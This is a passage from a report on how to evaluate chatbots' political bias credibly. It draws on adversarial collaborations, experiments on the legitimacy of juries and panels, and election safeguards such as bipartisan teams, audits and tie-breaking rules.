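Each researcher submits 250 questions that ordinary users have asked online. They exclude fringe positions with the same 30 percent filter as the LessWrong replication. Each researcher can then strike up to 50 questions from the other's list. The referee draws 200 at random from each list, for a total of 400.

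The instructions in the main test set no limit on length or style, because most users don't set one. Ruiz argues that short answers show which points the model prioritizes, so the researchers also run a second test with a 30-word limit. They agree to report it separately, whatever the results.

Three liberal and three conservative raters label each answer without knowing which model wrote it or who proposed the question. At six labels per answer, the main test needs 2,400 labels. An answer counts as one-sided only if at least two raters from each side say so. The researchers will also publish how many answers the liberal and conservative raters disagreed on.

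The two opposing experts choose as referee a statistician whom they both trust and who has never written about political bias in AI. Before the analysis, an assistant replaces "left" and "right" in the data with X and Y. The statistician learns which is which only after finishing the calculations.

**The analysis.** If L is the share of left-only answers, R is the share of right-only answers and n is the number of questions, the standard error of the lean is:

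standard error = √[(L + R − (L − R)²) / n]

The margin of error is 1.96 times this figure. Adding it to the measured lean and subtracting it gives a range of plausible values. The researchers agree in advance on what they will write in each case:

| Range of plausible values | Joint conclusion |
|---|---|
| Entirely above 20 points | The model leans strongly left, as Ruiz predicted. |
| Entirely between 10 and 20 points | The model leans moderately left, and both predictions were wrong. |
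| Entirely between −10 and 10 points | The model has no large lean, as Park predicted. |
| Entirely below −10 points | The model leans right, and both predictions were wrong. |
| Crosses one of these limits | The test can't decide between the conclusions on either side of the limit. |

Suppose that 22 percent of the answers are left-only and 5 percent are right-only. The lean is 17 points and the margin of error is about 5 points, so the plausible range runs from 12 to 22. This rules out Park's prediction but doesn't settle whether the lean is moderate or strong. With only 30 questions, the number in the Post's test, the margin would be about 18 points, and even a lean of zero would be possible.

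Both researchers sign the joint conclusion, and then each writes a page of comments. Ruiz might point to a larger lean in the 30-word test. Park might argue that some left-only answers were justified because the evidence favoured one side. Readers can weigh these arguments without wondering whether either researcher chose the questions or the analysis to get a particular result.

The protocol can settle how often the model gives one-sided answers, but not how often it should. It also can't correct an assumption that Ruiz and Park share, such as that every issue has only two sides. One scholar surveyed by Isch and colleagues criticised adversarial collaborations for implying that a debate has "two (and only two)" sides. An evaluator could ask someone who rejects both positions to review the protocol before testing begins.

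Speed is also a problem. Bowes and colleagues collected their data in 2022 and published in 2025. At that pace, newer models would replace GPT-5.5 long before the paper on it appeared. Ruiz and Park should therefore write the protocol so that others can rerun it on each new model, with fresh questions chosen by the same rules. They would then have to go through the slow part, reaching agreement, only once.

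### Evidence from AI research and on public trust

None of the 17 adversarial collaborations that Isch and colleagues list is about how AI models behave. Their topics include goal-setting, memory, consciousness and auctions. The main search took place in spring 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, so the list is not a complete guide to current work.

Mellers, Yuan and colleagues have since used AI to help run another collaboration, on whether people overestimate the number of minority faces in a display (*AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, June 2026). Language models organised the two camps' claims, identified the main disagreements and suggested experiments, which the researchers then refined. The two camps' confidence in the main hypotheses moved closer together after they saw the results.

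The study had no comparison group working without AI, so it can't show how much the models helped. Mellers and colleagues suggest that an AI tool could act as an impartial observer and make the process seem fairer. That role would be harder to accept in a dispute about AI's own political lean. If GPT-5.5 summarised Ruiz's and Park's arguments, either could reasonably object that the model was helping to design its own test. The researchers could still use a model to find gaps in the protocol if both checked its suggestions.

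The researchers also did not ask members of the public whether they would believe a finding more because opponents had produced it together. Isch and colleagues asked the participating scholars about quality, and Mellers and colleagues measured the two camps' confidence.

An evaluator could test whether this kind of collaboration increases trust by showing the same finding about a chatbot to three randomly chosen groups of readers. One group would read that researchers with opposing expectations designed the study together, another would read that the researchers all expected the same result, and the third would read nothing about the researchers. Comparing trust among Democrats and Republicans in each group would show whether the collaboration persuades people who dislike the finding. The descriptions should mention the researchers' predictions but not their party, since scientists who reveal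 their politics might lose credibility for that reason alone.

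## Choose a panel that people will accept when they dislike its verdict

Any evaluation of a chatbot's politics will disappoint some people, and a panel's legitimacy depends mainly on whether they accept its right to decide. If a panel concludes that the chatbot treats gun control fairly, people who already thought so will accept the verdict from almost anyone, but people who think the chatbot is biased will want to know who sat on the panel and why its opinion should count.

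Political scientists developed this idea by studying courts. *Losing but Accepting*, an article about the US Supreme Court, says that "legitimacy is for losers" because winners usually accept a ruling anyway. *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of Bush v. Gore, which settled the 2000 presidential election. People complied quickly, and the Court's standing did not measurably fall.

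When asked whether they trust a panel, some people will say yes because they expect it to agree with them. Researchers can avoid this problem by asking people to suppose the panel has made a decision they disagree with, and then asking whether it should still have the authority to decide.

### An experiment with content moderation juries

The most detailed evidence comes from social media, not AI. In the summer of 2023, Martel and colleagues asked 3,000 Americans about imaginary juries that decide whether posts on a platform such as Facebook should carry the label "harmfully misleading". Each participant rated 12 lay juries, six expert juries and two alternatives to a jury, such as a coin flip or a computer algorithm. The researchers randomly varied four features:

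- Who decides: lay jurors came from the platform's users or from a nationally representative pool, or they formed a "politically balanced jury". Experts were fact-checkers, journalists or specialists in the subject, such as health professionals for medical claims.
- Size: lay juries had 3, 30 or 3,000 members, while expert juries always had three.
- Qualifications: members of some lay juries had passed a test of news knowledge and reasoning.
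- Discussion: jurors either talked to one another or judged alone.

Participants imagined that they disagreed with each jury's decision and rated five statements, such as "Jury X can be trusted", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The legitimacy score is the average of the five ratings, and 4 is neutral.

| Who decides | Legitimacy score |
|---|---|
| Three subject specialists, with discussion | 4.33 |
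| 30 representative laypeople, with a test and discussion | 4.21 |
| Three subject specialists | 4.17 |
| 30 politically balanced laypeople, with a test and discussion | 4.15 |
| Three fact-checkers | 4.14 |
| Three journalists | 3.72 |
| Three politically balanced laypeople | 3.61 |
| Three representative laypeople | 3.45 |
| Three users of the platform | 3.15 |
| Computer algorithm | 2.97 |
| Head of the company | 2.79 |
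| Coin flip | 2.78 |

A politically balanced jury of three scored 0.46 points higher on legitimacy than three platform users and 0.17 points higher than three representative laypeople. But when the juries had 30 members, a test and discussion, the representative jury did at least as well as the balanced one. An evaluator can therefore choose between a balanced and a representative panel according to the evaluation's purpose, without expecting to lose much legitimacy either way.

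The head of the company scored about the same as a coin flip. This somewhat supports Hall's argument that people will not trust AI companies to grade their own products, although a chief executive deciding alone is different from a research team with a published method.

Increasing a lay jury from 3 to 30 members raised its score, but increasing it from 30 to 3,000 did not raise it further. Thirty raters are too few for most of the comparisons described earlier, which can require hundreds or thousands of ratings. Evaluators should base panel size on the precision they need, since a larger panel is unlikely to impress the public.

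Discussion raised the specialists' score by 0.16 points but barely changed the score of a balanced jury of three. Participants may have expected political opponents to quarrel or reach a deadlock, though the researchers did not test this. The survey also did not define "politically balanced". Three people can't divide equally between two parties, so participants had to guess what the balance would be. A real panel that publishes how many members come from each party might get a different reaction.

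The scores have other limits. Expert juries always had three members, so we can't tell whether 30 experts would have scored higher than 30 laypeople. Even the best juries scored only slightly above neutral, so participants did not strongly endorse any of them. Participants also only imagined the jury's decision, and a real one might have made them angrier.

### Republicans and Democrats preferred different panels

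Republicans rated the best lay juries higher than experts who discussed the content, while Democrats rated the experts higher and independents rated the two about equally. The parties gave lay juries similar scores, so they disagreed mostly about experts. Republicans still preferred three subject specialists to three laypeople, but by a smaller margin than Democrats did.

Republicans do not seem to object to expertise itself. They generally gave lay juries higher scores when members had passed the knowledge test, although the researchers found no such effect for politically balanced juries. Martel and colleagues suggest that Republicans doubt experts because of who the experts are rather than what they know. If so, publishing more of the experts' qualifications is unlikely to win over sceptical conservatives, and including experts they trust might help more.

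These differences create a problem for an AI evaluator, who can't know in advance which group a finding will disappoint. A finding that a chatbot has no political lean will mostly disappoint conservatives who think it leans left, and they are more likely to accept a good lay panel. A finding that it leans left may disappoint liberals, who are more likely to accept experts. Choosing the panel after seeing the result would be dishonest, so a reasonable solution is to use both kinds of panel and announce their separate tasks in advance.

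### Agreement matters more than procedure

Martel and colleagues told everyone to suppose they disagreed, so their experiment can't show how much disagreement itself damages legitimacy. Pan and colleagues measured this in a smaller experiment with 93 American Facebook users. Each user saw four real posts, each with a randomly assigned decision to remove it or leave it up. The researchers attributed one decision to a paid contractor, one to an algorithm, one to an expert panel and one to a jury of users. Participants learned only at the end that the decisions were not real.

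The researchers added five ratings into a legitimacy score with a range of 20 points. Decisions by experts scored 1.7 points higher than those by juries and 1.8 points higher than those by algorithms. People who most disliked the outcome gave scores about 7.4 points lower than people who most liked it, a gap roughly four times as large as those between experts and the other two. Disagreement lowered scores by similar amounts for all four processes, although 93 people are too few to rule out a modest difference.

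In their explanations, 30 percent of participants worried that jurors would impose their own views, and 26 percent thought jurors would not be selected strictly enough. A political quota could ease the first worry, and a knowledge test could ease the second. But one participant asked about the expert panel, "what are the experts experts in?" An evaluator should state the experts' fields in advance.

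Being impartial may not be enough to earn trust. Half of the participants chose the algorithm as the most impartial of the four, yet about a third chose it as the least trustworthy, often because they thought it would miss context or perform poorly. A balanced panel could have the same problem if people think its members are fair but don't know enough.

### Whether to disclose the panel's make-up

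Balance can raise trust only if people know about it, but experiments on newsrooms suggest that announcing that a panel has equal numbers from each side may raise trust only a little.

*In Diversity We Trust?* (DuBosar, Hmielowski and Rasul, 2025) reports three experiments on trust in news outlets. In the first, three groups read a description of an outlet with a chart of its journalists' politics, which showed equal numbers of liberals and conservatives, a large liberal majority or a large conservative majority. A fourth group saw no political information. People trusted the balanced newsroom about as much as the one whose politics were not disclosed, and trusted both more than either lopsided newsroom.

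According to *A newsroom's political makeup affects public trust, study finds* (Petrova, 2025), Democrats and Republicans both strongly distrusted a newsroom dominated by the other side. But they did not trust one dominated by their own side any more than a balanced one or one whose makeup was undisclosed. That experiment identified the sides by ideology. Two others used party labels, one of them with a fictional outlet, and both had similar results. By this evidence, an evaluator who fills a panel with liberals would lose conservatives' trust without gaining any from liberals.

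Balance may help more when people already distrust the decision-makers. This could explain the apparent conflict between these results and the jury experiment, in which balance raised legitimacy. Martel and colleagues compared balanced juries with other lay juries, including groups of ordinary platform users, whom many people distrust, while DuBosar and colleagues compared a balanced newsroom with one whose politics were unknown.

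An AI evaluator who doesn't disclose a panel's politics may not keep the trust that the newsroom with undisclosed politics had in the experiments, where nobody was accusing it of bias. Rice University's *Caught in the crossfire* describes an experiment with 3,653 people in which criticism by Republican politicians strongly affected how people, especially Republicans, viewed local news outlets. An evaluator who has already published the panel's make-up can at least answer such criticism with facts, although the experiment doesn't show that this would restore trust.

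A panel's variety alone may also fail to persuade people. *Diverse news, diverse perceptions?* found in an experiment in Flanders that including a wider range of people and viewpoints in a news item did not make readers find it more credible. Readers tended to focus on the opinions they already shared. Similarly, a conservative reading a balanced panel's report might remember only the conservative raters' complaints.

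### The cost of visible politics

Disclosing how many members a panel has from each side is different from publicising each member's opinions. Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2025), in *Politicized Scientists*, asked 1,700 Americans to rate invented scientists whose profiles included political posts based on real tweets. Compared with a neutral scientist, credibility fell by these amounts:

| Scientist's posts | Moderate | Strong |
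|---|---|---|
| Democratic | 7 percent | 11 percent |
| Republican | 9 percent | 39 percent |

The averages don't show that responses differed by party. Democrats rated neutral and Democratic-leaning scientists about the same but trusted Republican-leaning ones less. Republicans generally preferred moderately Republican scientists. A second sample of 2,000 people showed the same main pattern.

An evaluator who recruits equal numbers of outspoken experts from both parties could therefore still end up with one side less credible than the other. But the experiment tested scientists one at a time, so it doesn't show how people would react to a Democrat and a Republican who reached the same conclusion together. Such a pair might be more convincing than either expert alone.

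Excluding every expert who has expressed a political opinion in public would leave far fewer candidates. Alabrese and colleagues found that 44 percent of nearly 98,000 American academics on Twitter had taken a position on at least one of five political issues between 2016 and 2022. Evaluators should check candidates' public posts before appointing them, because critics will probably check them later.

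### What happens when people think a chatbot is biased

People's views of an AI model's politics also affect whether they learn from it. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) studied 2,144 Americans who held at least one common economic misconception, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Participants discussed the misconception with ChatGPT, which had three replies to persuade them of economists' usual view.

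Before the conversation, some participants read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources aligned with the other party. A stronger version added facts about the political activities of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and a photograph of him with a politician from that party. Other participants read a general warning that AI can be biased, or no warning.

Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by an average of 1.20 points on a 0-to-4 scale. It fell by 0.93 points after the milder partisan warning and 0.86 after the stronger one, so the stronger warning made ChatGPT 28 percent less persuasive. The share of people who completely changed their minds fell from 34 to 22 percent. The general warning had no detectable effect.

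People who received the stronger warning wrote more and argued more with the chatbot, rather than simply ignoring it. The warning's effect did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans, even though more Republicans than Democrats thought ChatGPT was biased against them when they had received no warning.

Suspecting political bias seems to matter more to people than knowing that a machine wrote the text. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans in which labelling a message as AI-written did not make it less persuasive.

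These results make it more important that a published evaluation be correct. To a conservative, the headline "Panel finds chatbot leans left" resembles the partisan warning in the experiment. More caution about the chatbot's political answers may be justified if the finding is right, but if it comes from a poor test, the headline could lead people to reject accurate information about taxes or trade. A convincing panel could make this worse, because more people would believe its mistake.

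The general warning had no effect, so evaluators may be able to admit that all panels make mistakes without losing much trust. However, DiGiuseppe and Robison tested warnings about a chatbot, not about its evaluators.

### A policy for disclosure

An evaluator should publish the number of people on each side, how they joined and how it determined their politics, ideally before the results exist. Critics can then object to the panel without knowing whether its verdict will suit them. Lay raters can stay anonymous. Named experts should disclose their qualifications, their financial interests and what they expected the evaluation to find, but they don't need to say how they vote.

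The newsroom experiments suggest that not disclosing an unbalanced panel's make-up might preserve more trust, at least until someone finds out. Withholding it would still be wrong, because readers need to know the make-up to judge how much it affected the finding.

### When experts serve better than laypeople

Experts are usually the better choice for factual questions that require special knowledge, such as whether a chatbot has described asylum law correctly. They also make sense when the panel must be very small, since three specialists scored well above three balanced laypeople in the jury experiment. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites polling that suggests Americans prefer independent experts' assessments of AI systems to companies' assessments of their own systems, and even to direct testing by the government.

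Laypeople are better judges of perceived slant than experts are. Experts in constitutional law, for example, have no special authority on whether opponents of abortion would feel that an answer treats them fairly. A lay panel is also better when many of the people who need to accept the result distrust experts.

The features that make lay panels more acceptable can also affect their findings. A knowledge test, like the screening checks described earlier, may remove more people from one side than the other, so the evaluator should recruit replacements from that side who have also passed it. Discussion can improve judgments, but it can also let a few confident people sway the rest. To address this, the evaluator can have everyone rate the answers alone, then discuss them and rate them again. Publishing both sets of ratings would show how much the discussion changed the result.

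An AI grader doesn't need to replace either group entirely. The computer algorithm's low score in 2023 suggests that people would object to giving a machine the final say, but it may not reflect current attitudes to chatbots. In *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception* (2025), people saw headlines with credibility ratings from either ChatGPT or the news service Ground News. They tended to discount Ground News's ratings when a headline conflicted with their politics, but did this less with ChatGPT's. People may therefore accept advice from an AI model while still wanting humans to decide.

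### Explain the verdict to people who dislike it

A panel's reasons may help people accept a decision they oppose. Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, tested this with 181 people and proposals on subjects such as raising the minimum wage and considering race and gender in hiring. Some participants used an interactive display that placed people along a line from opposition to support. Participants could read about these people's lives and hear recordings of them describing relevant experiences. They had to look at three people with different views before seeing the decision.

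All the participants faced decisions that went against their stated preferences. Those who used the display still saw the decisions as more legitimate, and reported more trust and a better understanding of other people's views. But they did not consistently become more willing to engage with people who disagreed with them, and seeing the range of views sometimes made divisions more obvious.

An AI evaluator could publish short explanations from raters on both sides with each disputed answer. For example, a reader who thinks a chatbot's answer on immigration is fair could see that several raters marked it down because it left out the effect on wages. The reader might still disagree but would know that the raters had a reason. The evaluator should choose the explanations at random from each side, since picking the most eloquent ones could make one side look more reasonable than it was.

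### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to randomly vary the political make-up of a panel evaluating an AI model and measure whether people accept its findings. The closest is probably *Communicating and combating algorithmic bias* (2024), which concerned race. Its 597 participants expected fairer results from an AI system, and trusted it more, when they saw signs of racial diversity in its training data or among the workers who labelled the data. They used these signs as a mental shortcut, which suggests that a balanced panel could also make an evaluation look better than it is.

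Research on citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people discuss a public issue, has a similar gap. *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies* (2026) leaves to future research how people's opinions of individual members combine into an opinion of the whole panel.

An AI evaluator could adapt the survey suggested earlier for adversarial collaborations, in which randomly chosen groups read the same finding about a chatbot. Each group would read a different description of the panel: all Democrats, all Republicans, equal numbers of each, or no political information. Participants would first say whether they think the chatbot leans left, leans right or is neutral. The survey would not need to deceive anyone if four panels matching these descriptions had really reached the same finding. The main result would be how much people accepted a finding that contradicted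 their earlier opinion.

The formula given earlier provides the sample size this survey would need if acceptance scores on a 7-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.5 and 40 percent of participants dislike the finding. Detecting a difference of 0.46 points, the advantage of balanced juries over platform users, would take about 170 people who dislike the finding for each description, or about 1,700 participants in all. Detecting the 0.17-point advantage over representative juries would take about 12,000 participants in all. Repeating the survey with the opposite finding would show whether balance increases acceptance among both Democrats and Republicans who dislike the result.

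## Apply the safeguards of election administration

Election offices have long produced results that the losing side has to accept. In more than 70 countries, independent bodies run elections. Much of the United States instead elects partisan officials to do this and relies on the two main parties to check each other. Evaluators of AI models can copy some of these checks, although the evidence on how well they work comes from elections, not AI evaluation.

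### How the parties check each other

In Cattaraugus County, New York, inspectors may not open a polling place until at least one inspector from each party has arrived (Cattaraugus County Board of Elections, 2021). In New York City, senior officials from each major party hold a key to one of the locks on the ballot store, so neither party can open it alone (New York City Board of Elections, 2025).

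When a machine can't read a vote, people decide what the voter meant. The Nevada Administrative Code (2022) lets city clerks appoint a board to do this, with members from different parties "if practicable". Arizona's boards also log their decisions for later review, according to Informing Democracy's *Duplication*. Observers can watch much of this work, but their powers are limited. In Virginia recounts, for example, they may not challenge ballots, according to Verified Voting's *Virginia Recount Laws*.

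After the count, officials check the totals in a canvass before making them final. Many states also audit the result by recounting a sample of the ballots, often between 1 and 10 percent.

Each safeguard has a rough match in an AI evaluation:

| Election safeguard | Matching step | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Paired poll workers | One person from each side handles the prompts, answers and data. | A stuffed ballot box breaks a clear rule, but a slanted choice of prompts may not. |
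| Two-party teams for unclear ballots | A liberal and a conservative judge each disputed answer. | The law defines a valid vote, but no law defines a fair answer. |
| Observers | People from each side watch the evaluator select prompts and calculate scores. | Observers could leak the prompts to a company, which could train its model on them. |
| Canvassing board | A two-party group checks for missing answers and excluded raters before publication. | The number of ballots should match the number of voters, but a test has no correct number of prompts. |
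| Audit | New raters judge a random sample of the answers again. | A recount should give the same total, but new raters may honestly disagree with the first ones. |

An evaluator therefore has to decide in advance how much disagreement an audit should tolerate. If 70 percent of all answers are fair, the share in a random sample of 400 could be four or five percentage points higher or lower by chance.

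### One unclear ballot in Virginia

In 2017 a single ballot decided who would control Virginia's House of Delegates. The Democratic candidate in the 94th District, Shelly Simonds, appeared to have lost to the Republican incumbent, David Yancey, by 10 votes. A recount then put Simonds ahead by one.

One voter had filled in the bubbles for both candidates, drawn a slash through the one for Simonds, and chosen Republicans in the statewide races. According to MPR News' *Judges erase one-vote lead in Virginia, throwing state politics into disarray* (2017), Republican leaders said that a Republican official at the recount thought the vote was clearly for Yancey, but that a Democratic official persuaded him not to count it. The next morning, the Republican official wrote to the court that this was a mistake. 13News Now reports that he had signed off on the ballot but said he was confused at the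 time.

Three judges awarded the vote to Yancey, which tied the race at 11,608 votes each, and later refused Simonds's request to reconsider. State law required the election board to break the tie by lot. The board planned to put each name in a film canister and draw one from a ceramic bowl (MPR News, 2018). Yancey won the draw, and Republicans kept their majority.

The two-party team did not work as intended. Under the Virginia Department of Elections' instructions (2023), officials may challenge a ballot if they can't agree on what the voter meant, and the recount court then decides. Here the officials had agreed, at least on paper, so the disagreement emerged only after everyone knew one vote would change the result. Democrats objected that the Republicans had accepted the count a day earlier.

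A pair of AI raters could fail in the same way if they talk before recording their verdicts. The more persuasive rater might sway the other, and the published data would show agreement. A company or a critic might later ask to reopen a single rating because changing it would change which model came first.

### Why a fair answer is harder to define

The judges at least had a written standard. The Virginia Administrative Code requires recount officials to use state guidelines to decide what a voter meant. VPAP's *Added Ballot and State Guidelines to Determine Voter Intent* (2017) reports that the state had 130 examples of disputed ballots. None matched this ballot exactly, but two were similar. In each, the voter had marked more than one candidate and then added an arrow or a circle, which made the choice clear enough to count under the guidelines.

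An evaluator could write a similar book of examples for raters. One example might be a chatbot answer that gives equal space to both sides of the debate on school vouchers but ends by saying that most experts are sceptical. Specifying whether to label this answer "two-sided" or "one-sided" would make raters' labels more consistent.

The book could not settle whether the voucher answer is fair. Virginia's election board has legal authority to set the standard for ballots, but an evaluator has no such authority, so a conservative who dislikes its examples has no reason to accept them. Election officials are also trying to work out what a voter intended, and the voter presumably did intend something, but there is no similar fact that makes a judgment of fairness correct. If liberals think the voucher answer is fair and conservatives don't, the evaluation should measure that disagreement, and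 training raters to agree would hide it. Evaluators should therefore use examples only for descriptive labels, such as whether an answer mentions an opposing argument, and let raters judge fairness for themselves.

### Whether partisan officials favour their own side

Ferrer, Geyn and Thompson (2023), in *How Partisan Is Local Election Administration?*, tested whether local election officials help their party's presidential candidates. They collected the results of 5,880 elections for these officials in 1,313 counties across 21 states. They then compared counties where a Democrat had narrowly won the office with counties where a Republican had, because such counties should be alike on average except for the official's party. Comparing all Democratic officials with all Republican ones would be misleading, since Democratic counties tend to elect Democratic officials.

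Election officials gave their own party an estimated advantage of less than 0.4 percentage points. Estimates from four versions of the analysis ranged from −1.1 to 0.3 points, and none differed significantly from zero. Turnout and election policies were also similar under officials of both parties.

An advantage too small for the study to detect could still decide a very close election, and a few officials could have cheated without changing the average much. The results cover only county officials, not state ones. But they are good evidence that a typical local official does not noticeably tilt elections.

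The researchers found the same pattern among officials who could not run again, so fear of losing the next election probably does not explain it. They think it more likely that officials from the two parties have similar views on how to run elections, and that their choices have only modest effects on results. Two-party safeguards might also contribute, since most of the states studied require officials to appoint poll workers from both parties. The study did not compare places with and without these safeguards, so it can't show how much they matter.

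These findings are relevant to the staff who run an AI evaluation, because collecting answers and adding up scores are also tasks with clear rules. They are much less relevant to raters, whose job is to make judgments that the rules leave open.

Partisan officials remain unpopular even though they behave neutrally. One of the researchers, writing in The Conversation, cites a survey in which 75 percent of both Democrats and Republicans wanted a nonpartisan method of selecting election officials.

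### What makes an audit convincing

Jaffe, Loffredo and colleagues (2023), in *What Effect do Audits Have on Voter Confidence?*, ran two experiments with a sample of 2,000 Americans. In the first, everyone read that a Democrat had won a recent presidential race. Some also read that audits had not changed the outcome, with or without a figure for the difference that one state had found in its vote count. The table shows how much each message changed confidence that the candidate with the most votes had won:

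| Message about the audits | Change in confidence |
|---|---|
| No figure for the difference | +0.005 |
| A difference of 0.02 percent | +0.060 |
| A difference of 1 percent | +0.055 |

The two larger effects are statistically significant but small, at about a sixth of a standard deviation. People reacted almost identically to differences of 0.02 percent and 1 percent, even though the second is 50 times as large. None of the messages significantly changed confidence that the election was secure or that officials had counted votes as voters intended.

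In the second experiment, participants chose which of two counties had the more trustworthy result, based on six randomly varied features. Publishing the audit's results increased confidence more than any other feature, and keeping them from the public reduced it most. People had more confidence in audits that covered 10 percent of the votes than in those that covered 1 percent. The number of errors the audit found (0, 10 or 100) had no consistent effect.

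Using an outside contractor raised confidence overall, while using state or local officials had no clear effect. Republicans and independents strongly preferred contractors, but Democrats trusted them less. An AI company that hires an outside evaluator could likewise reassure one side and worry the other. None of the audits in the experiment had a two-party team, so the results don't show whether one would have satisfied both parties.

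These results suggest that an AI evaluator can disclose its mistakes without losing much trust. If a second group of raters finds that 1 percent of the labels were wrong but the ranking of models stays the same, the evaluator should report both facts. The experiment on publication also supports releasing the full answers and ratings, not just the final score.

### Telling people about two-party oversight

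Cao and Athey's *Voter Confidence and Electoral Participation* is the most direct test of whether balance raises trust in elections. In the two weeks before the 2022 midterms, they recruited about 14,000 registered voters by email. Half read that both parties oversee elections and that neither can change the outcome alone, while the other half read general information about the midterms. To encourage close reading, the researchers offered the first group a chance to win a $20 gift card for correctly answering a question about bipartisan oversight.

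The share of people who fully trusted the results rose by about 5 percentage points, and the effect was similar across the parties. About 12 percent of those assigned to see the oversight message did not finish the survey, compared with less than 1 percent of the others. If distrustful people were more likely to leave, the message would seem more effective than it was. The increase remained when the researchers allowed for extreme patterns of dropout.

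Official records later showed that the message had reduced voting:

| Group | Turnout without the message | Turnout with the message |
|---|---|---|
| All participants | 60.0 percent | 58.5 percent |
| Republicans | 75.4 percent | 72.8 percent |
| Republicans who felt less threatened by Democrats | 66.1 percent | 59.5 percent |

After adjustments for differences between the groups, the overall drop was 1.4 points and statistically significant. Before the adjustments it was only marginally significant, so it is less certain than the rise in trust. Cao and Athey suggest that people who trusted the process and expected their party to win felt less need to vote.

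People's stated intentions did not predict their behavior. In a preliminary summary, Cao, Athey and Donner (2023) reported that the message raised by 4.3 points the share of people who said they would definitely vote. A month after the election, the message's effect on trust remained only among people who remembered that it was about two-party oversight. They made up just over a quarter of those who had read the message and answered the follow-up survey.

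An AI evaluator who announces a balanced panel might see a similar modest rise in trust. But people might also become less careful, for example by checking fewer of a chatbot's claims or reporting fewer bad answers. A trust survey would not detect this, so the evaluator should also measure behaviour.

### Winning and agreement with the rules

Winning affects trust more than procedures do. For *Contingent Confidence*, Clinton (2025) surveyed more than 54,000 registered voters before and after the 2024 presidential election. When news organisations projected that Donald Trump had won, the share of voters who were confident in the national vote count immediately rose by 31 points among Republicans and fell by 12 among Democrats, although officials had not changed how they counted votes. Politicians' statements may explain part of the shift, but the rise among Republicans was about six times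 the effect of Cao and Athey's message, on a slightly different measure.

Post-election surveys from 2008 to 2024 show a similar pattern in individual states. They also suggest that people are more confident when they agree with the voting rules. The surveys covered four rules: photo identification, postal ballots for everyone, automatic registration and registration on election day. The table shows differences in the share of people who were confident in their state's count, after adjustments for other factors:

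| Comparison | Republicans | Democrats | Unaffiliated voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their party's presidential candidate won the state, compared with lost | 32 points | 6 points | Does not apply |
| They agreed with their state's choices on all four rules, compared with none | 15 points | 5 points | 21 points |

Among Republicans, agreeing with the rules mattered about half as much to confidence as winning did, while among Democrats the two mattered about equally. These surveys can't prove that agreement causes confidence, but an experiment with 15,000 people before the 2024 election supports the idea. Participants were less confident in hypothetical elections that used rules they opposed. Requiring photo identification increased confidence in every party group, even though Democratic leaders mostly oppose it.

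In the surveys, people's confidence fell more when they opposed a rule than it rose when they supported one. An AI evaluator should therefore look first for rules that either side strongly rejects. Before testing begins, the evaluator could show people from each side its rules, such as those for choosing prompts and treating refusals, and ask which would make them reject the result. Replacing one of those rules may increase trust more than adding a safeguard that everyone mildly likes.

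Agreement on rules can also break down. In 2008, Republicans' average agreement with the voting rules was 2 points higher in Republican-leaning states than in Democratic-leaning ones. By 2024 the gap was 31 points. A method of testing AI that both parties accept today could become a partisan issue if politicians attack it.

### Deadlock at the Federal Election Commission

Giving each party an equal number of seats can prevent a body from deciding anything. The Federal Election Commission, which enforces campaign finance law, has six seats, and no party may hold more than three. Most enforcement actions need four votes. This stops either party from using the commission to punish its opponents, but it also lets three members block an investigation. After a 3–3 vote, the commission usually dismisses the complaint.

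A tie therefore favours whoever benefits from inaction. If an AI panel needs a majority to call a model biased, the model's defenders can block that finding with half the votes. Critics can likewise block a finding of fairness if that is what requires a majority.

The commission also could not take enforcement votes from September 2019 to December 2020, apart from about a month, because it had only three members. A balanced panel that requires both sides to be present faces the same risk, since either side could stop the work by staying away.

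### The Maricopa County review

The 2021 review of ballots in Maricopa County, Arizona, failed for the opposite reason, since one side controlled it. After Joe Biden won the county in 2020, Republicans in the state senate hired Cyber Ninjas, a cybersecurity company whose chief executive had shared claims of election fraud, to examine about 2.1 million ballots. The company's hand count found 99 more votes for Biden and 261 fewer for Donald Trump than the official result. But its report also questioned thousands of other ballots, and county officials rejected those claims.

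The review broke several standards in the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Bipartisan Principles for Election Audits*, which 28 state and local election officials endorsed. Under these principles, auditors should publish their method well in advance and election officials should keep custody of the ballots. Cyber Ninjas changed its procedures during the count, and the county had to replace voting machines because it could no longer be sure they were secure.

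Jaffe and colleagues note that Arizona Democrats quickly attacked the review as partisan. They suspect that this review and a similar one in Wisconsin explain why Democrats in their experiment distrusted outside contractors. They did not test this explanation, but it is a warning for AI evaluators that one badly run project could damage trust in others with the same label.

The Maricopa hand count nearly matched the official result, but a sceptic had little reason to trust its method. Similarly, if a group that campaigns against "woke AI" tests a chatbot without outside involvement and finds no bias, its finding may be correct. The chatbot's defenders would still have reason to reject the group's next test if it found bias.

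### Tie-breaking rules for an AI panel

The rule for ties can change a finding as much as the raters do. Suppose one liberal and one conservative judge 1,000 answers. They agree that 700 are fair and 100 are unfair. They disagree about the other 200, of which the liberal calls 150 fair and the conservative calls 50 fair. The published result then depends on what happens to the 200:

| Treatment of the disputed answers | Answers called fair |
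|---|---|
| Count them as unfair | 70 percent |
| Let another conservative decide | 75 percent |
| Draw lots | About 80 percent |
| Let another liberal decide | 85 percent |
| Leave them out | 87.5 percent |
| Count them as fair | 90 percent |

The table assumes that an extra rater always agrees with the first rater from the same side. Adding a seventh member to a panel of three liberals and three conservatives could therefore give one person control of every close decision.

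Virginia itself uses different rules for different tasks. Disputed ballots in a recount go to a court. But when officials copy ranked-choice ballots and can't agree on what a voter meant, they must treat the ballot as invalid, according to guidance from the Virginia Department of Elections. An AI evaluator could also match the rule to the decision:

1. **Fairness:** Do not break the tie. Report that both sides called 70 percent of answers fair, both called 10 percent unfair, and they disagreed on 20 percent.
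2. **Facts:** Send the dispute to a referee whom both sides chose beforehand, and publish the evidence for the decision.
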